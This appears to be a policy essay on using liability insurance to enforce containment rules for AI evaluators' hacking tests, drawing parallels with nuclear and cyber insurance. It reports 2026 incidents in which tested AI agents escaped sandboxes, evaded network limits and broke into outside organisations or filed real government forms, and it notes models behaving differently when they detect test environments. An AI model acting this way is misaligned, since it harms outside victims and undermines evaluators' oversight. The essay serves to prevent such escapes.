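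Lawyers often make it harder for insurers to learn which security measures work from the break-ins they pay for. For a 2023 article, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and investigators. They found that lawyers who managed the response to a break-in often told investigators not to recommend improvements or put their findings in writing, because a claimant might obtain the report in court. This can lower the cost of a lawsuit, but it makes the next break-in harder to prevent.

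The interviews can't show how often this happens. Trout, who is much more optimistic about insurers, accepts that it happens sometimes and thinks only new laws that require companies to disclose more and make it clearer who is liable can stop it. An evaluator's insurer would face the same temptation after an escaped test. Anthropic, Irregular and AISI all published accounts of their mistakes in 2026, and a cautious insurer's lawyer might have advised them to say much less.

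Insurers also keep data from one another. According to Woods and Moore, some of the insurers with the most claims data treat it as a competitive advantage. Trout and colleagues expect AI insurers to have less reason to keep their data secret, because data about AI systems loses its value within months.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to help AI companies limit their liability without making AI systems much safer. They base this on cyber insurance, where most insurers still set premiums mainly by a customer's revenue or industry, so customers save little by improving their security. AI systems are harder to assess than computer networks, and experts agree even less about which safeguards work.

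Trout replies that even crudely priced insurance can do some good. If premiums rise with the size of a company's operations, expanding a risky activity costs more, so the company may do less of it. An evaluator might then run fewer hacking tests, but the premium would give it no added reason to check its firewall.

### Nuclear power

In the early 1950s, electricity companies in the United States were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because they couldn't buy enough insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires the operators of large reactors to carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell them. This maximum was $60 million in 1957 and has been $500 million for each site since 2024.

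If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, which raises the total to roughly $16 billion. The act caps liability at that total, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate victims for anything beyond it.

The act also channels liability to the operator, so victims don't have to work out whether the fault lay with the operator, the builder or the maker of a valve. In most countries with nuclear power, victims can sue only the operator. American law lets them sue a supplier too, but the operator's insurance covers the supplier's liability. After a serious release of radiation, victims generally don't have to prove carelessness.

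Private insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the cover. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the power stations regularly and charges more to insure those it rates less safe. According to Trout, its ratings agree fairly well with government inspection reports and with the industry's safety index, which is normally private.

The insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study worked out from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once every 400 years of running a reactor, while the leading government estimate had been once every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

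Insurers can judge a risk well without reducing it. Trout writes that serious incidents at American reactors have fallen to less than a tenth of their earlier rate, "in no small part thanks to insurers". It is hard to tell how much insurers contributed. The government keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear power station, and the whole industry changed its practices after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Every large reactor must have insurance, so there are no uninsured ones for comparison.

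The operators may have done at least as much as the insurers to make nuclear power safer. Each might have to pay for another's accident, and all would suffer if the public turned against nuclear power. After Three Mile Island they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects power stations and accredits their training programmes. Shavell had used nuclear operators' training as an example of something an insurer can't check cheaply, but an industry body with experienced staff can check it more easily.

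### Should AI have a similar system?

Trout has argued for adapting the nuclear system to AI since *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), and the 2025 article sets out a detailed plan. Under this plan, the few companies that build the most powerful models would have to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance against specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers couldn't exclude those catastrophes, and developers couldn't meet the requirement by buying the insurance from a company they own.

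Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover at an annual price of 6% to 10% of the policy limit, so a $300 million policy could cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects the market to fail above about $500 million. The developers would then need to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government could force insurers to create a pool like the nuclear one.

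Trout argues that the effect of mandatory insurance depends heavily on the details of the law. A law that required many companies to buy $100 million of cover, but let insurers exclude catastrophes, would achieve little because insurers would spread their attention over many small policies and the largest developers would insure themselves.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also considers nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) says the nuclear system would be hard to copy in practice, for reasons including disputes over what counts as an AI incident. Instruments can detect a release of radiation, but several organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 didn't notice until someone told them.

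Reactors also change far more slowly than AI models, so an inspector's knowledge stays useful for longer. Trout's best answer is that AI is much easier to test, since nobody can deliberately melt down a working reactor to study the result.

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather require companies to report risks and incidents, as California's SB 53 does, than rely on liability and insurance. The two approaches are compatible, and Trout also wants more reporting. But reporting alone wouldn't compensate anyone. Insurance alone might not change much either. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI points out that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause unless the law makes them liable.

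Trout's plan wouldn't help the furniture retailer, because it covers only catastrophes and applies only to developers. Channelling might be more useful. If the law made the developer pay for any accident in a test of its model, the retailer wouldn't have to find out which company had left the firewall open.

### When did insurers make a difference?

Some of the best evidence comes from petrol stations. American station owners must show that they can pay to clean up leaks from their underground tanks, and many states helped them do this through public funds that charged everyone the same. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in 1995, so owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied 14 years of records and found in 2011 that the change had reduced leaks by more than 20%.

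That study compares private insurance with a public fund rather than with no insurance, so it doesn't refute Abraham and Schwarcz. It does show that owners take more care when their premiums depend on the condition of their equipment. Insurers could easily find out how old a tank was and how it was built, and owners had few other ways to meet the legal requirement.

Insurance may fail to make an industry safer when precautions are harder to observe, as they were in coal mines. Around the 1910s, American states began to require employers to compensate injured workers regardless of fault, and most employers insured against the cost. Trout credits this system, and the insurers' safety engineers, with much of the 50% fall in workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945. But the economic historian Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose after states introduced these laws. One likely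 reason is that miners worked in small groups spread out underground, where neither employers nor insurers could easily supervise them.

Insurers also told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of their attention. An evaluator with a $5 million policy might get only a questionnaire, because a visit from an engineer could cost a large part of the premium. Hartford managed to inspect small customers by specialising in boilers and spreading the cost of its engineers over thousands of them. Even sceptics such as Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can reduce accidents. Most of the success stories Trout found involve mutuals.

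A specialised insurer with no competitors could still slow safety improvements if its customers were liable only for carelessness. It might avoid funding research that raised the industry's usual standard, because customers that fell short of the new standard would become easier to sue. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for accidents whether or not its customers had been careless, so it would gain more by preventing them.

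Evaluators are a mixed case by these measures. Their policies are small, and there are too few evaluators to support an insurer like Hartford. But it is much easier for an engineer to check whether a test network reaches the internet than whether a whole company is secure.

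## Which containment rules could an insurer require and check?

The most useful rule an insurer could require is that evaluators block internet access from their test machines by default and prove before each run that the block works. This rule would probably have stopped nearly all the known break-ins at outside evaluators in 2026, and an engineer can check it easily. Other good rules, such as live monitoring, are harder to check or make tests less realistic. Insurers can enforce rules only on evaluators that buy insurance, which no law appears to require.

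### The standards so far

Irregular promised an open white paper on running hacking tests safely, including when a test should have internet access, but it doesn't appear to have published it by early December. Its account of the incidents only outlines its plans, which include more manual review of what models do and an internal team to challenge the firm's assumptions about containment.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate powerful agents, so it covers test environments directly. It recommends limiting agents to a list of approved internet addresses where possible, giving them a written scope, and building a way to stop them quickly. It also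 recommends that organisations contact the affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly after an incident.

The closest fit is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026). It covers only testing, not agents in ordinary use, and expressly includes tests run with the model's safeguards reduced or disabled.

Other standards are less useful to an insurer. In October, UK AISI described the technical practices it thinks AI organisations most urgently need. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported this as guidance on gaps in training and evaluation, but according to AISI's own summary, it still has to develop the practices with industry. An international network of government institutes completed its first best-practice document around the time it met in Seoul in July, according to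 AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That was probably too early to draw on the year's incidents, since OpenAI did not disclose the Hugging Face break-in until July 21.

The start-up AIUC bases its insurance on AIUC-1, a standard for companies that sell or use finished agents. An insurer couldn't use an AIUC-1 certificate to check whether a test network is sealed. No industry body appears to have published a containment standard for evaluators.

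A policy needs rules with yes-or-no answers, such as "no machine in the environment can reach an unapproved address, and the evaluator tested this in the 24 hours before the run". An insurer couldn't copy the government guidance into a policy unchanged, because phrases like "where possible" leave the evaluator to decide what is possible, and the insurer and the evaluator could argue about that for years after a break-in.

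### Closing the network

AISI's environment had an open connection by design, whereas Irregular's environments had them by accident. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. It paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), had tightened its network controls and resumed most testing by October 1. AISI says staff must now justify internet access.

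A block needs testing because people can be wrong about whether it exists, as Anthropic and Irregular were. An insurer could supply a small program that tries to send a message from each test machine to the insurer's server before the agent starts. If the message arrives, the run doesn't begin. This would take seconds, and the insurer would have its own evidence instead of relying on an answer on a form.

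The program would have to run on the target machines too, because Anthropic's research model reached the internet through its targets. The program might have missed the route Mythos 5 used, which opened only after the model found login details inside the exercise, so the evaluator also needs a block around the whole environment that nothing inside it can change.

Approved addresses also carry some risk. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* that agents used a public web security service to get around limits on their internet access. An insurer should ask for a short list of addresses and a reason for each.

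OpenAI had not given its agents internet access, but they found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, so blocking access by default would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI has since promised more isolated environments, closer monitoring of its models' reasoning and faster escalation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The US agencies tell organisations to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations. For the most capable models, an insurer should require a second barrier that would still hold if the first failed.

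### Names, targets and instructions

Checking a fictional company's name takes a few minutes, and a better check would have prevented the attacks on the real company with the same name. But a search can miss an obscure website, as Irregular's did, and somebody could register the name the next day. Registering the domain would be safer for the evaluator, and usually costs less than $20 a year. The insurer could then confirm the registration with the registrar. Registration wouldn't protect companies with similar names, so the evaluator would still need the network block.

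Several agents looked outside the test after their task became impossible, or seemed to. The research model's target had shut down, Trajectory Labs had set an impossible task, and some of AISI's prompts made the intended solution look unavailable. This can also happen in tests unrelated to hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a Claude model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August.

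An insurer could require proof that someone has solved the task by the intended route, and could require the test to stop automatically if the target fails. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are solvable. Some alignment evaluators deliberately set impossible tasks to see what a model will do. An insurer shouldn't forbid these tests, but it should require them to run on a sealed network.

A written scope costs almost nothing to add, and the insurer can check it by reading the prompt. But it justifies only a small premium discount. Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 were much less effective after three turns than immediately, and the Australian guidance warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone. AISI now says that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

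### Watching the run

Live monitoring could have stopped AISI's agents sooner and might have ended the longest runs in Irregular's environments before they did much damage. Irregular objects that ordinary alarms flag nearly everything in a hacking test as an attack.

Suppose an evaluator performs 5,000 runs in 72 hours, and a person needs 20 minutes to review each alarm. If the monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of runs, reviewing the false alarms takes about 17 hours. At 20%, it takes about 333 hours, so the evaluator needs five people reviewing at all times to finish within the 72 hours.

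The evaluator can avoid much of this work by monitoring the edge of the environment instead of the agent's behaviour. In a sealed test, any traffic that gets out is a reason to stop the run, however many times the agent has attacked its practice targets. AISI's first warning came from data leaving a test machine. In a test with open internet access, somebody has to decide whether each connection is legitimate, so monitoring takes more work and is less effective.

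Software that reads an agent's reasoning and actions can help, but it has limits. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that can stop a conversation but may miss problems or flag legitimate activity. The service reviews actions asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for approval before acting. The stop could come too late to prevent an irreversible action, such as deleting a stranger's records.

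An insurer could check the monitoring with an unannounced drill, for example by triggering a harmless alarm on a Sunday night and timing how long the evaluator takes to stop the run. AISI stopped everything within about an hour, which would be a reasonable first target. The drill would also show whether anyone covers for an absent manager, so it might have exposed the gap at Trajectory Labs.

Keeping logs lets the evaluator find a break-in later, though it doesn't prevent one. Anthropic discovered its January case in August, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would never have found it. Two years would be a better minimum, because the main US hacking statute gives victims two years to sue after they discover the damage. The insurer could ask to see the logs of a few randomly chosen runs. Developers might object that the logs contain confidential information about their models,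 so the evaluator should agree with its customers in advance on who may read them and where.

### Consent and warning the victim

Epoch AI proposed three minimum standards for evaluators after Trajectory Labs' agents probed its website. As Neely summarises them, an evaluator should obtain informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards.

A consent rule is easy to apply when a test involves a known organisation. Trajectory's agents were looking for answers to Epoch's benchmarks, so Trajectory could have asked Epoch whether the agents could use its live site. But Irregular could not have asked the company with the shared name, because it didn't know the company existed. An insurer could combine consent with the network block by requiring the owner's written consent for every outside address an agent may attack or probe. An agent that only downloads tools from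 a public site would not need written consent if it follows the site's terms.

Existing rules do little to ensure that victims hear about a break-in. GovAI finds that these rules don't reliably get incidents reported or independently investigated. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that companies still decide how, when and what to report. In October, the White House's task force on AI said developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm, according to Hoefer. The task force also began designing a process for AI companies to notify federal officials, but those officials might not warn the victim. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the US practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

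An insurer could require the evaluator to warn a victim within, say, 72 hours of identifying it. The insurer could check this by comparing the date the evaluator's logs show the victim was identified with the date of the warning. Many liability policies forbid the policyholder to admit fault without the insurer's consent, so a cautious lawyer might delay the warning. The policy should therefore state that a factual warning never reduces the cover.

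| Rule | 2026 case where it would have helped | Cost to the test | How an insurer could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network blocked by default and tested before each run | Irregular's environments; AISI; Trajectory Labs | Seconds per run, but less realism | Its own test program on every machine |
| Evaluator owns the fictional company's domain | The company with the shared name | Under $20 a year | Confirmation from the registrar |
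| Proof that the task is solvable, and an automatic stop if the target fails | The research model; some of AISI's runs | An hour or two per scenario | A recorded solution and a staged failure |
| Written scope | Possibly AISI and the research model | Almost nothing, though it may change the model's behaviour | Reading the prompt |
| Live monitoring with power to stop | AISI; Trajectory Labs | Staff time and interrupted runs | An unannounced drill |
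| Logs kept for two years | Anthropic's January case, found in August | Storage and confidentiality | Random requests |
| Owner's consent for real targets | Epoch AI | Days of waiting for a reply | Signed letters |
| Warning within 72 hours | Anthropic's January victims | None | Dates in the logs and messages |

The costs and time limits in the table are rough estimates.

### What can the insurer do about a broken rule?

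It makes sense for an insurer to refuse cover to an evaluator that doesn't follow the cheapest and most important rules. An evaluator shouldn't be able to pay a slightly higher premium and leave its network unchecked. Discounts suit more expensive measures, such as better monitoring, where how much an evaluator needs depends on the tests it runs.

An insurer can also make a rule a condition of the policy, so an evaluator that breaks it loses some or all of its cover. In English law, the Insurance Act 2015 generally prevents an insurer from relying on a broken safety condition if the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. For example, an evaluator that forgot to check a company name could still claim if its agent attacked a company with a completely different name.

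Such a condition could also leave the furniture retailer unpaid. British law addresses a similar problem in car insurance. The insurer must generally pay an injured stranger even when it could refuse its own customer, and it can then try to recover the money from the driver. An evaluator's policy could work the same way. For instance, the insurer could pay the retailer in full, then collect $250,000 instead of the usual $50,000 from an evaluator that had skipped the check.

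Inspection gives an insurer better information than a questionnaire, but it can cost too much for a small policy. In the earlier pricing example, $51,000 of a $221,000 premium was left for the insurer's expenses, profit and uncertainty. An engineer's visit before each of the evaluator's four tests might cost $20,000 in all, which the insurer could just afford. If a small nonprofit paid a $20,000 premium with the same 30% loading, one $5,000 visit would use up the insurer's whole margin.

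Insurers could share the expense by funding one body to inspect test environments and publish which ones passed. Neely gives the example of Lloyd's Register, which insurers funded in the nineteenth century to find out which ships were likely to sink. Its surveyors examined a ship once, and many insurers could use the result. A similar body for test environments would need only a few engineers, since there are few evaluators.

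After a loss, the insurer can investigate and change its rules based on what it learns. Liability policies normally require the policyholder to cooperate, so the insurer can demand logs that a victim would have to go to court to get. It might also find evidence elsewhere. Transluce's reports on escaped agents, which two AIUC employees helped write, relied on public records. In the first, Cable and colleagues examined tens of thousands of apparent agent queries and found three attempts to hack public data providers. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found two more failed attempts, against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archives.

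Both reports were public research rather than investigations of an insurance claim, but an insurer might use the same method to discover that a customer's agents had reached the internet without the customer reporting it. Public records are incomplete, and it is hard to tell whose agents left them. Cable and colleagues linked some of the activity to OpenAI through shared targets, methods and timing. An insurer would want to confirm such a link with the customer's logs before refusing to renew a policy.

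### Would developers demand insured evaluators?

No developer appears to have said publicly that its evaluators must carry insurance, but developers have a good financial reason to require it. In the earlier example where a jury divided the blame for the retailer's loss, insurance covering the evaluator's whole share would have cut the developer's cost from $710,000 to $270,000.

A developer could set the containment rules instead, as Anthropic already does for some outside testers. The developer knows the model better than an insurer does and can cut off an evaluator that breaks the rules. But it is in a hurry to release the model, and it didn't notice the problem in Irregular's environments for months. An insurer has no release date to meet and would have its own money at risk.

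An evaluator can still go uninsured if its customers allow it, and one with few assets has little to lose by doing so. A developer that demanded insurance without paying more for the test might drive away nonprofit evaluators, so it should expect to pay a fee that covers the premium.

Insurers would also have no influence over some of the most important tests. AISI is a government body and generally doesn't buy commercial insurance. OpenAI ran the Hugging Face test itself, and a large developer can choose to bear its own losses. Of the organisations whose tests reached outsiders in 2026, Irregular and Trajectory Labs are the most likely to need an insurer's approval. A developer could still make the same containment rules a condition of AISI's access, and AISI made its own changes without an insurer asking.

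Neely thinks publicity has done more than any law to discipline evaluators, because Trajectory knew that Epoch would publish its own account. Publicity works when the victim notices the attack and has an audience. The companies that Claude broke into hadn't noticed, so Irregular and Anthropic faced no such pressure until Anthropic searched its files.

### Could the checks keep up with new models?

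Insurance policies usually last a year, while developers release new models every few months. AISI was slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and an insurer that approved a test environment in January could also easily fail to reconsider it by June.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verifying and auditing AI safety before there is a settled way to measure it. For example, there are no agreed methods for testing whether a model would try to undermine human control. If an insurer based its price on a certificate that a model was well behaved, it might be relying on very weak evidence.

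Most of the rules in the table avoid this difficulty because the insurer inspects the environment, not the model's motives. One check, for example, is whether a machine can connect to the insurer's server. But a stronger model may escape through a flaw that the check doesn't cover, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The insurer's approval should therefore expire after certain events as well as on set dates. Surveyors re-examine a ship after serious damage or a major alteration, and an insurer could likewise require a new inspection whenever an evaluator changes its network or begins testing a much more capable model.

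The US agencies recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. An insurer could require that, before the test, a model at least as capable as the one being tested try to escape the environment. But the evaluator would need to run this check somewhere an escape couldn't harm anyone, which is the same problem it was trying to solve. A fully disconnected copy of the network would be the safest place.

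### Would the tests become less informative?

Sealing the network makes some tests less realistic, as Irregular warns. If a model fails a sealed test that it could have passed online, the developer might think the model is safer than it is and release it. The release could then do the public far more damage than a few escaped tests would.

Evaluators can reduce this loss. AISI opened its connection so that agents could download tools, but it could have put a large collection of tools on a local server. An evaluator can also build copies of websites, software registries and other services, though the copies are imperfect and Trajectory's agents recognised theirs. Detection matters most in alignment evaluations, where a model may behave differently if it detects that its surroundings are fake. It matters less in testing whether a model can break into a well-defended network, because a good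 practice network requires much the same skills.

For the few questions that need the real internet, an insurer could cover a small number of open runs and require a person to watch each one. If an evaluator did this for 10 of its 5,000 runs, each lasting 20 hours, and paid the watchers $100 an hour, it would cost $20,000. Three people on duty at a time could finish the work within 72 hours. Watching all 5,000 runs would cost $10 million.

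Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but they may be enough to show that a model has an ability. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. If the model succeeds less often, showing the ability would take more runs, and a developer that wants them can pay for more people to watch.
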